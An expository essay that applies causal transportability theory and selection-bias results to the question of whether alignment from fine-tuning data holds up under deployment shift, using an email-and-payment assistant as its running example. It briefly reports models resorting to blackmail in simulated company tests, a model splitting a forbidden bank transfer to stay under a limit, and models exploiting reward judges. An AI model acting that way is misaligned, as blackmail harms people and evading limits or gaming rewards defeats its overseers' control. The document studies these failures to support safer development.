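# When curated fine-tuning data keeps a model's intended behaviour under deployment shift

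## The problem: aligned on the training examples, deployed somewhere else

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a vast general collection. After pretraining alone, the model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, which is the core of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls post-training. They use fine-tuning to make the model useful and to align it, meaning to make it behave as they intend, for instance by answering honestly and declining to deceive people. The examples come from one mix of situations, the training distribution, but users put the model into another, the deployment distribution. Whether the intended behaviour carries over depends partly on which examples the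 developer selected.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on chat transcripts in which a person asks a question and the assistant answers. Reviewers have kept only the transcripts with honest and helpful answers. The company then connects the assistant to an employee's mailbox and payment system. The assistant reads incoming messages, decides what needs doing and calls tools, which are programs it runs by writing a command in a fixed format. It may take twenty steps before a person checks its work. Settings like this are called agentic. None of the training transcripts show what to do when an email asks for a list of clients, or when the quickest way to finish a task is to pay an unapproved invoice.

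Something close to this has happened in practice. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use. They judge that this was enough for chat but too little for agentic settings. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* had given models full access to a fictional company's email and let them send messages without approval, and some of them resorted to blackmail. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on those blackmail tests, though its follow-up still found concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments. Agentic assistants are now a consumer product. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes assistants that watch for useful things to do across a person's apps. One might notice that a television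 the user bought has become cheaper, look up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

### What a developer selects at each stage

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a situation and a response, and adjusts the model to make that response more probable in that situation. Curation here means choosing which transcripts to include and in what proportions. Those proportions depend on whether they are measured in examples or in tokens (word fragments). *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, lists a mix of 9.01 million examples. The two categories in which the model acts through tools make up 45.7% of the examples but only 33.9% of the tokens the model learns from, because the general tool-use examples are short and worked mathematics is long. A team preparing an email assistant could report its share of tool-use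 data by either measure.

Preference data consist of two or more responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Training moves the model towards the preferred kind of response, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the judgments. At this stage, the developer chooses the prompts, the responses to compare, and the people or models that judge them. The stage is optional, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, developers often skip it for agents and for reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. In those cases, the model presumably learns more of its conduct from the demonstrations.

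In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The data contain no responses, so curation means choosing the tasks and the scoring rule. Chang and colleagues drop the tasks that the model already solves and, at most stages, those it never solves, so a task may be kept for a weak model but dropped for a strong one. They also put most of the stages with checkable rewards first and leave the preference reward, where a judge scores open-ended answers, until last. They do this because a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during long training.

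All these choices change what the model learns from. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the curation of pretraining data as an intervention on the training distribution, with the model's later performance as the outcome. The argument is about pretraining, but nothing in it is specific to that stage, so it extends to fine-tuning.

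### Quality and relevance

A quality filter keeps or drops an example according to how good its response is. The "judge" that rates the response can be a person, a formula or another model. In the running case, a language model might rate every transcript from 1 to 10 for honesty and helpfulness, and the developer might keep those that score 8 or more.

Judges differ widely in what they count as quality. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) complain that the term is often underspecified. To test it, they sorted examples by one simple measure at a time, split them into low, middle and high bins with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each bin. The response ratio, which is the share of an example taken up by the answer, best predicted useful training. This is a helpful finding about efficiency, but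 a long deceptive answer also has a high response ratio, so a developer who wants honesty has to choose a judge that can detect dishonesty.

A relevance filter keeps examples whose situations closely resemble deployment and drops the rest. For the email assistant, the simplest version keeps a transcript only if the assistant calls a mailbox or payment tool in it. More elaborate versions estimate how much each example would improve performance on a target task. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026), which treats quality and relevance as separate factors, argues that such methods mostly score examples one by one and so don't check how well the selected set as a whole matches the target. For example, the thousand transcripts that score highest for relevance to email might all be requests to move a meeting.

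The two filters can disagree about the same transcript. In one transcript, a user asks how to tell a client that the firm has overcharged them, and the assistant gives a candid, tactful answer without calling a tool. The judge gives it a 9. In another, the assistant has access to a mailbox and is asked to settle the month's invoices. It opens the same folder three times and writes a clumsy summary, but it stops to ask before paying an invoice whose bank details have changed. The judge gives it a 5 because of the clumsy work. The quality filter keeps the first transcript and drops the second, and the relevance filter does the reverse.

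Only the second transcript demonstrates the pause before an irreversible payment, which favours filtering for relevance. But the same filter would also keep a transcript in which the assistant pays the suspicious invoice without asking. Requiring transcripts to pass both filters drops both of the transcripts just described, and may leave very few. Which loss matters more depends on how deployment differs from training.

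### Three ways in which deployment can differ

The mix of situations may change while the right response to each stays the same. Suppose 1% of the chat transcripts concern payments, against 20% of the work in the mailbox, and the assistant errs on 1% of ordinary requests and 30% of payment requests. Its overall error rate is then about 1.3% on the training mix and 6.8% in deployment, although the assistant has not changed. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), which supplies much of the formal theory, gives a medical example. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they only have to reweight the Los Angeles results to match the ages of New York's population.

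The right response to the same situation may also change in deployment. The training transcripts show the assistant telling any colleague who asks what is in a manager's calendar. A hospital whose rules forbid this then deploys the assistant. Giving the calendar transcripts more weight in training would make the problem worse, since every one of them demonstrates the forbidden behaviour.

In the remaining kind of shift, the intended rule still holds but a circumstance that nobody recorded has changed. The rule might be to follow instructions from people entitled to give them. The person typing in a chat is nearly always the user and entitled to give instructions, but an email that says "please send me the client list" may come from the mailbox's owner, a colleague or a fraudster. If 99% of such requests are legitimate in the training data and 60% are legitimate in deployment, the error rate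 of an assistant that learned to comply with those words rises from 1% to 40%.

The last two kinds can look identical in the transcripts alone, because in both the same words now call for a different response. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with a variation on their trial in which nobody has measured age, only language proficiency, which tends to go with age. Proficiency differs between the two cities. The populations might differ in age, in which case the trial's result may need correcting, or people of the same age in New York might have learned the language earlier, in which case it needs no correction. Measurements of proficiency cannot show which explanation is right. The right remedy for the email assistant also depends on the cause. It needs new demonstrations if the rule has changed. If the sender was not recorded, developers need to add verified information about the sender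 to what the assistant reads, then train it on examples that include this information.

The classification depends on what the transcripts record. Gaining a payment tool counts as a change in the mix of situations if each transcript lists the tools available to the assistant, and as an unrecorded circumstance if the transcripts omit them.

### Causal graphs

The remedy depends on what has changed, and outcome data alone may not reveal that, so a developer needs a way to write down assumptions about what causes what, such as a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable has an underlying equation that gives its value as a function of the variables with arrows into it and of background factors outside the graph. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one, because it rules out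 a direct effect.

Suppose users of an assistant can switch its tools on or off, and its logs record whether each request is hard, whether tools are on (T), and whether the assistant breaks a rule (V). Hard requests make both tool use and violations more likely, and tool use itself also makes violations more likely. Suppose that half of all requests are hard, and that users switch tools on for 80% of hard requests and 20% of easy ones. With tools on, the assistant breaks a rule on 30% of hard requests and 10% of easy ones. With tools off, it breaks a rule on 20% of hard requests and no easy ones.

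The logs would then contain violations in 26% of the sessions with tools and 4% of those without, a difference of 22 points. Much of this difference arises because the sessions with tools contain most of the hard requests. We can isolate the effect of the tools by comparing what would happen if they were switched on in every session with what would happen if they were switched off in every session. Pearl and Bareinboim write such an intervention as do(x), which means replacing the equation that normally sets the variable with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. Under do(T = on), half of the requests are hard again and the violation rate is 20%. Under do(T = off), the rate is 10%, so the tools cause 10 of the 22 points. P(V | T) is the violation rate in sessions where tools happened to be on or off, while P(V | do(T)) is the rate we would see if somebody set them.

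In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) carried out an intervention of this sort on two older models, giving each the same prompts and policies with and without access to a bank-transfer tool. In one case, the user requested a $2,000 transfer when the limit was $1,000. Without tools the model refused, and with them it made two transfers of $1,000, which the policy also forbade. But a model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the experiment partly compares what a model says with what it does. In a further run, in which the software blocked forbidden transfers, the model tried to send the whole $2,000 at once, although Yu and colleagues state that both tool runs supplied identical observations and used deterministic output. Either something else varied or the output was not quite deterministic, so even in a small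 simulation it is hard to change one thing and keep everything else fixed.

A graph also implies which variables carry information about which. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them adds nothing about the other. Take the request for the client list again. Whether the sender is entitled to the list affects the text of the email, and the text affects the assistant's response:

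entitlement → text → response

The assistant sees only the text, so entitlement can affect its response only through the text. Given the text, the response is therefore independent of entitlement, whereas the intended response depends on entitlement directly. When honest and fraudulent emails have the same wording, no choice of training examples can make the assistant comply with one and refuse the other. At most, training can give it a sensible habit for cases of doubt, such as checking with the owner of the mailbox.

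The reading reverses where two arrows meet at the same node. Two independent causes become dependent once we learn about their common effect, or about anything further downstream. If we toss two fair coins and learn only that at least one landed tails, the chance that the second is tails is two in three. If we also learn that the first landed heads, the second must be tails. Passing a filter is a common effect of whatever features the filter responds to, so selection can create associations in the training data that did not exist before.

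### The question

Write x for a situation as the assistant sees it, u for the circumstances that the record leaves out, and P\* for probabilities in deployment. Let m be the model that results from fine-tuning on the examples that a given filter keeps. Its error rate in deployment is

Σ P\*(x) · P\*(u | x) · Pr(m's response to x is not the intended response to x and u),

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and u. The intended behaviour survives the shift if this number stays below whatever the developer can tolerate, which for an irreversible payment may be very low. Each kind of shift enters at its own place. A changed mix alters P\*(x), a changed circumstance alters P\*(u | x), and a changed rule alters what counts as the intended response. The filter acts only through m.

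Does the intended behaviour survive a given filter and shift, and how could the developer know before deployment? The second question is harder because the developer has plenty of training data but knows P\* only in part, and usually relies on a judge to identify the intended responses. More data may not help. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a judge that favours long answers, in a project with no unbiased human ratings to compare it with. Collecting more of that judge's scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Before calculating anything, the developer has to state which parts of the sum may differ between training and deployment, and mark them on the graphs with Pearl and Bareinboim's selection nodes.

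## Stating what differs in deployment and what can be carried over

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim devised it to carry the results of trials on people from one population to another. For an assistant, one setting is where a developer trains and tests it, and the other is where people use it. To draw the diagram, the developer has to list the possible differences. A graphical test then shows which results carry over and what correction they need. The examples below apply the method to the email assistant, an extension that no experiment has checked.

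### Two questions, two diagrams

A developer who asks whether the assistant's good behaviour will carry over to a hospital could be asking how the trained model will behave there, or whether the demonstrated rule, the one the training examples follow, is the rule the hospital wants. In the calendar example, tests may show that the model discloses a manager's appointments 99% of the time in both hospitals and offices. Its behaviour is then easy to predict, but it is not what the hospital wants. Conversely, stopping before paying an invoice with changed bank details is the right rule for a mailbox, but a model trained on that rule may fail to apply it twenty steps into a task.

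To predict the model's behaviour, we can treat fine-tuning on a given dataset as the intervention x, and whether the assistant does what the developer intends as the outcome Y. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) draws a graph of this kind, in which a process generates a dataset, the dataset shapes the learned model, and performance depends on both the model and the process. The study compares datasets that happen to have some property with datasets on which the experimenter has imposed it, because a property that was not imposed also carries information about where the data came from. The same problem can arise with alignment data. If the teams that collect many tool-use transcripts also review them more carefully, we will wrongly attribute the benefits of the reviewing to tool use when we compare existing datasets.

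To judge the demonstrated rule, the developer needs a graph without the trained model. Its nodes are the situation, the unrecorded circumstances and the demonstrators' response. In the hospital case, a selection node points at the response, so the developer needs new demonstrations. Test results can help only with predicting the model's behaviour, so the rest of the method deals with that prediction.

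### Drawing the diagram

The developer begins with a causal graph that holds in both settings. Say Z records whether a task is ordinary chat or requires tools. The kind of task and the fine-tuning both affect whether the assistant behaves as intended, so arrows run from Z and from x to Y. The developer then takes each variable in turn and asks whether its equation, or the background factors that feed into it, might differ in deployment. If they might, the developer adds a selection node S with an arrow to that variable. Here customers will bring more tool tasks than the tests contained, so S points to Z:

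S → Z → Y ← x

There is no arrow from S to Y, which amounts to assuming that, for a given kind of task, the model behaves as intended equally often in both settings. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, point out that leaving out a selection node is a stronger assumption than including one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) likewise defines the node as marking a possible discrepancy, so a developer in doubt should add it. But if every variable has a selection node, the two settings share no mechanism and the tests provide no evidence about deployment.

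A selection node S works as a switch and, unlike Z, does not vary from task to task. Setting it to s\* makes the graph describe deployment, so P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s\*). The developer can therefore tell whether something differs between the settings by checking in the graph whether it depends on S.

Some differences are harmless. For example, cautious customers may choose the more carefully fine-tuned of two assistants, which puts a selection node on x. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the developer can ignore this node, because the question is what would happen if somebody set x, regardless of who would have chosen which model. They consider only differences that arise naturally between populations. If the developer filters the training examples, recovering a distribution from those that remain is a separate problem.

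### The separation test and the formula

The developer wants to know P\*(y | do(x)), the rate of intended behaviour in deployment after fine-tuning on x. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a quantity transportable if the diagram, experiments in the first setting and observations from both settings together determine it uniquely. It is not transportable if two causal models agree with the diagram and all the data but give different values for it.

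To test for this, the developer deletes any arrows into x and looks for a set of measured variables Z that makes Y independent of the selection nodes, given x. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. In the diagram above, the only path from S to Y runs through the kind of task, so Z passes. The formula then follows in two lines:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s\*) · P(z | do(x), s\*)

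= Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z),

where the sums run over the values of z. The first line splits the rate by kind of task. In the second, s\* drops out of the first factor because Z separates Y from S, and do(x) drops out of the other because fine-tuning is assumed not to affect which tasks customers bring. The tests supply P(y | do(x), z). Counting tasks in deployment supplies P\*(z), with no experiment there.

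Suppose the company has added some tool tasks to its tests, and the assistant behaves as intended on 98% of chat tasks and 70% of tool tasks. The test mix is 90% chat and 10% tools, so the overall result is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%.

In deployment, 30% of tasks are chat and 70% need tools, which gives

0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 70% = 78.4%.

A developer who quotes the first figure for deployment overstates the rate by almost 17 points, although every measurement was correct.

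The formula also needs overlap. Mehrotra and colleagues require every value of Z that occurs in the target population to have some chance of occurring together with the treatment in the source population. If the company had tested the assistant only on chat, it would not have the 70% figure to reweight.

### An unrecorded reader

In many of the tests, somebody reads each of the assistant's steps as it takes them. In deployment it mostly works alone. Suppose that this affects its behaviour, perhaps because a reader's replies correct its course, and that nobody recorded which tests had a reader. The diagram then has a second route from a selection node to the outcome:

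S′ → reader → Y

Knowing the kind of task does not block this route, so Z is no longer S-admissible and the 78.4% figure no longer follows. To see how much this can matter, suppose a reader was present in 80% of tool tests but will be present in only 10% of tool tasks in deployment, while every chat task has a reader in both settings. Each row below describes one way the assistant might behave.

| Intended behaviour on tool tasks with a reader | Without a reader | Tool tasks in the tests | Tool tasks in deployment | All tasks in deployment |
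|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 75% | 50% | 70% | 52.5% | 66.2% |
| 85% | 10% | 70% | 17.5% | 41.7% |

All three rows produce the same test results, so more tests of the same kind would not show the developer which row is true. The 78.4% figure depends on the first row, which assumes that the reader makes no difference.

The company can fix this by recording whether a reader is present, both in the tests and in deployment, and including this in Z. If the assistant then scores 75% in tests with a reader and 50% in tests without one, the formula gives 66.2%. The fix still requires overlap. If every tool test had a reader, recording the reader's presence would not help, because the company would never have seen the assistant work alone.

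It may be tempting to use something the logs already contain, such as whether the task ran during office hours, as a stand-in for the reader. Pearl and Bareinboim's example of language proficiency shows the danger, because the effect at a given level of proficiency depends on how old people at that level are:

P\*(y | do(x), z) = Σ P(y | do(x), age) · P\*(age | z).

The last factor can differ between cities even when the effect at each age is the same. Similarly, someone might read every step during office hours in testing, while nobody is there to read them during office hours in deployment. Reweighting by office hours would then give a precise but wrong answer.

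Mehrotra and colleagues simulated transporting an effect estimate from a population where the true effect was 70 to one where it was 40, generating 5,000 datasets under each of three set-ups. Every adjustment set that contained the variables needed for separation gave unbiased estimates. Adding other causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, while adding variables that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome made them less precise. So a company that can label only a few features should start with those likely to change the assistant's behaviour, such as task difficulty, since a conspicuous difference, such as the customers' industry, may not matter.

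Comparing two training sets can require fewer variables than predicting the rate for either. Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of a programme against cognitive decline, in which blood pressure changes how much the programme helps while a gene changes only the baseline risk. Carrying over the difference in risk requires only blood pressure, while carrying over the risk itself also requires the gene. Likewise, if the absence of a reader lowers the scores of two fine-tuned models by the same number of points, the gap between them does not change. But the developer would need some reason to believe that the two drops are equal.

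### When fine-tuning affects Z

So far fine-tuning has had no effect on Z. But suppose Z is whether the assistant asks the owner before it acts, which fine-tuning is meant to influence. The weights must then describe deployment with this particular model in place:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x)).

If no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of model and Z, then P\*(z | do(x)) equals P\*(z | x), which the company can estimate from a pilot. Suppose the assistant behaves as intended in 96% of tasks when it asks first and 76% when it doesn't. If it asks in 70% of test tasks, its overall rate there is 90%. If it asks in only 30% of pilot tasks, the predicted rate falls to 82%.

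Pearl and Bareinboim consider a drug that acts partly through a biological marker such as cholesterol. Once doctors learn that the marker predicts disease, other treatments begin to target it, and the relation between the drug and the marker changes. The formula lets researchers reuse the original trial's results and measure only this new relation.

Difficult tasks probably make the assistant more likely both to ask and to go wrong. Asking (Z) is then a common effect of difficulty and whatever S represents, so conditioning on Z opens the path S → Z ← difficulty → Y, as with the two coins. The developer therefore has to record difficulty as well.

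Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, knew of no published example that argued convincingly that an effect could be transported only by adjusting for variables the treatment itself affects. Such cases may be more common with AI assistants, because users adapt to what a model does well, so even the mix of tasks may depend on the fine-tuning. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a related point about evaluation, that future inputs may depend on the model's own responses, the interface and the workflow, and that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce those inputs. However, an agent's logs can record intermediate steps that would be hard to measure in a medical trial.

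### When the outcome itself has a selection node

If S points directly at Y, no set of measured variables can separate them. The diagram needs this arrow when the way behaviour depends on the task and the fine-tuning may have changed, for instance because the deployed software cuts off the assistant's context after ten steps. It also needs the arrow when the developer's idea of acceptable behaviour has changed, since Y records whether the response is the intended one. In either case, the test results cannot replace measurements made in deployment. If nothing unrecorded influences both x and Y, the developer can still learn the answer by deploying the model and observing P\*(y | x). Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transportability, because it does not use the earlier experiments.

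Even that fails when there is a hidden common cause. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this by constructing two models that agree on every available measurement. Their proof uses abstract binary variables, but we can illustrate it with an assistant that has tools. Half of all requests are hard, nobody records which, and users switch tools on for the hard requests and off for the easy ones. During testing, the assistant breaks a rule exactly when tools are on for an easy request or off for a hard one. Users never create such a mismatch, so violations appear only in experiments. In deployment nobody experiments, and the assistant breaks a rule on every request.

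One explanation is that the pattern has reversed, so that the assistant now breaks a rule when the tools suit the request. Another is that it now always breaks a rule. Both explanations fit the tests, the experiments and the deployment logs, so no analysis of the existing data can distinguish them. But if the company switched tools on for everyone, the assistant would break a rule on half of all requests under the first explanation and on all of them under the second.

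Bareinboim and Pearl show that a selection node further upstream of the outcome can also block transfer when hidden common causes link the variables in certain ways, which makes a large diagram hard to judge by eye. The do-calculus offers a systematic method, with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule is valid when the graph implies a particular independence. The developer uses the rules to look for an expression in which S appears only in terms without do. The developer can then estimate the terms with do from experiments in the first setting, and the terms with S by observing deployment.

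Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, reports that a causal effect of the form P\*(y | do(x)) is transportable if and only if such a rewriting exists. The 2013 paper adds an algorithm that either returns a correct formula or stops at a structure in the graph that proves no formula is possible. It also proves that the three rules, with ordinary probability, are enough to derive a formula for every transportable effect. Because of these completeness results, a developer who gets a negative answer can stop looking for a better adjustment and either measure something else or make more assumptions.

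The guarantee holds only if the diagram is correct, and it doesn't cover errors from finite samples. The rate may be identical in both settings even when the answer is negative, because a negative answer means only that the stated assumptions don't establish this. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their analysis as a worst case in which any variable may alter the effect of any other, and note that assuming some effects don't interact can make more quantities transportable. When exact transfer fails, the data may still narrow the answer to a range.

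### What the data establish and what a network learns

Transportability concerns what an analyst who knows the diagram could work out from the data. A network fine-tuned on the same data may learn something else. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with digits. In the first setting, the label is the first digit minus the second, with some noise. In the target setting, it is the third digit minus the second. An analyst who knows that the operation is the same and only one input differs can learn subtraction from the first setting and apply it in the target with no new examples. A network trained only to predict the label would learn to rely on the first digit and make errors in the target.

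The email assistant could fail in the same way. In a chat, the entitled person has usually written the latest message, so the transcripts fit both "follow the entitled person" and "follow the latest message". In a mailbox, someone else may have written the latest message, and the two rules would then lead to different behaviour. Even if the developer knows which rule was meant and can show that it holds in deployment, fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the model learned it. Frauen and colleagues raise the same difficulty for reward functions, since two of them can produce identical outputs in training but encourage very different behaviour after a shift.

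Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also consider the case where no diagram is given. Their algorithm tries the possible ways of matching operations and inputs across the two settings, fits a predictor for each, and keeps the one that does best on held-out target examples. The digit example has 98 candidate predictors. In simulations with a vocabulary of ten symbols, the algorithm did as well as an analyst who knew the structure after about five labelled target examples when the data showed the intermediate steps, and after about fifteen when they showed only the final answer. When the target needed an operation that the source lacked, the algorithm did no better than training on target data alone. Pooling the data from both settings did worse, by one to two nats of prediction error. Each additional nat means the predictor gives the right answer about a third as much probability.

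They also built a neural version, with components designed to represent shared operations and their inputs. Where transfer was possible, its error stayed 0.1 to 0.3 nats above that of the explicit search. So even a network designed for the task did not learn everything it could have from the data, and ordinary fine-tuning includes no such components. This limitation matters less for predicting the behaviour of a finished model, because what the model learned is already fixed and the tests measure it directly. But if the company retrains on the same dataset, it may get a somewhat different model, and the old test results apply to the new model only to the extent that such runs produce similar models.

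### Must the developer know the graph?

Huitfeldt and colleagues object that the method requires too much knowledge. The variables in Z have to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the settings, which they think will often be implausible. They imagine a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Most people would expect no effect elsewhere either. But if unmeasured causes of heart disease differ between the two populations, the separation test fails, and the method cannot predict the rate of disease under treatment. In some cases, they prefer to assume that a particular measure of effect stays constant, such as the ratio of the risks with and without treatment. They accept that this assumption needs its own justification.

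Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their diagrams require more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, but reply that any transfer of findings requires it. This seems true of the assistant. A developer who quotes 95.2% for deployment is assuming that no selection node affects the outcome, and one who quotes 78.4% is assuming that the mix of tasks is the only difference that matters. The diagram makes these assumptions explicit, so a colleague who has watched customers use the product can dispute them. The homeopathy case is a reason not to ask for more than one needs, since a comparison between two datasets may still hold in deployment when a predicted rate does not.

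Data can help establish what carries over. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets without a known graph, although it still assumes that both settings have the same graph. A company can also use a pilot to check whether the arrow from S to Y is really absent, by comparing rates on the same kind of task. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general protocol. It fits one model of a language model's behaviour on several environments and another directly on a new environment, then measures how much their predictions differ in the new environment. A large gap would show that the company had left out something important. A small gap would be weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because the pilot may not include the conditions that matter, such as a long task with nobody watching.

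### Which variables does a conversation have?

A medical trial comes with variables such as age and dose already defined, but an email thread does not. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), standard transportability theory requires that both settings share the same variables, the same causal graph and the same meaning for each intervention, and that the mechanisms that may have shifted are known. The paper aims to relax this requirement using causal abstractions, which relate a detailed causal model to a coarser one.

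A language model runs with the same weights in testing and deployment, so if Z recorded the whole input and the software around the model stayed the same, the distribution of its responses given Z could not change. But almost no long input from deployment will have appeared word for word in the tests, so overlap fails. Grouping inputs into broad kinds, such as "tool task with no reader", restores overlap but brings back the assumption that inputs of one kind are alike in the ways that matter. The developer therefore has to choose, without a theorem to determine the choice, features coarse enough to recur and fine enough to capture what changes the assistant's behaviour.

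The labels also have to mean the same thing in both settings. If the task labels come from a classifier that was trained on chat and often mistakes long tool tasks for chat, the relationship between the recorded and actual task type will differ in deployment, which is the same problem as with language proficiency.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses another difficulty in extracting variables from a model's internal activations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them. The same would be true of using tools and working unsupervised if the assistant never did one without the other in the tests. A developer can fix this by varying them separately in the tests, with some tool tasks supervised and others unsupervised.

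### Proposals for language models

Joshi and colleagues come closest to proposing selection diagrams as a research programme for language models. They write about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and suggest treating transportability as a theory of when an edit to a model's stored knowledge will generalise. They ask whether its criteria could predict which prompts an edit should affect before anyone makes the edit, but leave the question open and report no experiment that answers it. Frauen and colleagues cover alignment, but they use potential outcomes (what would have happened under each development choice) rather than selection diagrams.

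Two other papers apply parts of the theory to evaluation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates a judge's cheap scores against a small set of trusted labels, then uses the scores to evaluate a different model. It states that the calibration must remain correct on average for the new model, and adds an overlap condition and an audit to check the transfer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a causal model to show how keeping only correct answers can bias tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Neither paper addresses whether the behaviour shown in a set of fine-tuning examples will carry over to deployment.

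None of these works applies a selection diagram to alignment data, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to have done so. The theorems hold for any system that satisfies their assumptions, including a fine-tuned assistant. No one has yet tested whether developers can draw diagrams of deployment accurate enough for the formulas to predict how their models will behave.

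## What a filter does to the examples that remain

A selection diagram marks differences that arise by themselves, such as customers bringing more tool tasks than the tests contained. A developer who filters the training examples creates another difference, because the model then learns only from the transcripts that pass. Statisticians call this problem selection bias. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) describes a study of job training in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. The sample therefore overstates earnings, and a larger sample does not reduce the error. The paper also gives conditions under which selected data still support correct conclusions about the whole population. These results apply to fine-tuning transcripts too, although the paper does not discuss such transcripts.

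### The inclusion indicator

In the graph of the demonstrated rule, which leaves out the trained model, x is the situation in a transcript and y is the response the transcript shows. The filter adds a variable I, the inclusion indicator, which equals 1 if the transcript passes and 0 if it doesn't. Arrows run into I from every feature that affects whether a transcript passes, whereas a selection node has only outgoing arrows, as Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) note in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*.

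The rule demonstrated in the pool is P(y | x), but the developer can estimate only P(y | x, I = 1) from the filtered set, where I = 1 marks the examples the filter kept. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that filtered data alone determine P(y | x) if and only if y is independent of I given x, in which case the two distributions are equal. Otherwise, recovering the original rule requires more data or more assumptions.

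Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(y | x, I = 1) = P(y | x) · P(I = 1 | x, y) / P(I = 1 | x).

The factor on the right is the pass rate of response y divided by the average pass rate in situation x. If every response to x has the same chance of passing, the factor is 1 and the rule does not change. Otherwise, responses that pass more often than average become more common in the training data.

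### Filters on situations

Suppose the developer keeps every transcript in which a payment tool is available and one in ten of the rest. The filter depends only on x, so it changes how often each situation appears but not the mix of responses within it. A filter like this cannot correct a bad rule, such as the one in the calendar transcripts.

A filter can still reduce coverage. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) requires every situation to have some chance of passing the filter, which is the counterpart of overlap. A low pass rate also makes estimates noisier, because fewer examples remain.

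Some filters that seem to select for the situation also depend on the response. The simplest relevance filter for the email assistant keeps a transcript only if the assistant calls a mailbox or payment tool in it. When a user asks it to pay an invoice with changed bank details, the best response may be to check with the user before calling any tool. The filter drops every transcript in which the assistant does this. If demonstrators checked with the user in half of these cases and paid immediately in the other half, the filtered set would show only immediate payment. The developer can avoid this by filtering on whether a mailbox or payment tool was available.

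A filter can also change the rule without depending on the response at all. Suppose half of the emails in the pool come from sales firms and half from law firms, and that 90% of the senders in each are entitled to what they ask for. Entitled senders ask for the client list in one email in ten at sales firms and one in a hundred at law firms, while fraudsters ask for it in one in ten at both. The demonstrators knew who each sender was and complied only with the entitled ones, but x contains just the text of the email. They complied with 90% of requests for the list at sales firms, 47% at law firms and 83% overall. Keeping only the sales firms' transcripts therefore raises the rate of compliance with the same words from 83% to 90%. The graph shows why:

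I ← type of firm → text ← entitlement → response

Two arrows meet at the text, so once we know the text, the type of firm carries information about entitlement and hence about the response. Bareinboim and colleagues use a graph with the same structure to show a case where the original rule is not recoverable. One remedy is to add the type of firm to x. Zadrozny states the general requirement that a learner's input include every variable that affects selection.

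### Filters on responses

A quality filter adds an arrow from y to I, so the filtered set no longer determines the pool's rule. The developer usually doesn't mind, since the purpose of the filter is to change that rule. But the new rule depends on the judge. If we sort responses into those that match the intended behaviour (good) and those that don't (bad), Bayes' rule becomes

odds of good after filtering = odds of good before filtering × (pass rate of good responses / pass rate of bad responses).

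A judge that passes 90% of good responses and 10% of bad ones multiplies the odds that a response is good by nine. If 80% of a pool is good, the odds are 4 to 1 before filtering and 36 to 1 afterwards, so 97.3% of the remaining responses are good. A pool that was already 97.3% good would produce the same filtered set if the judge passed good and bad responses at the same rate. Bareinboim and colleagues prove their impossibility result for selection on the outcome with a similar pair of models, which match on all the selected data but differ on the population.

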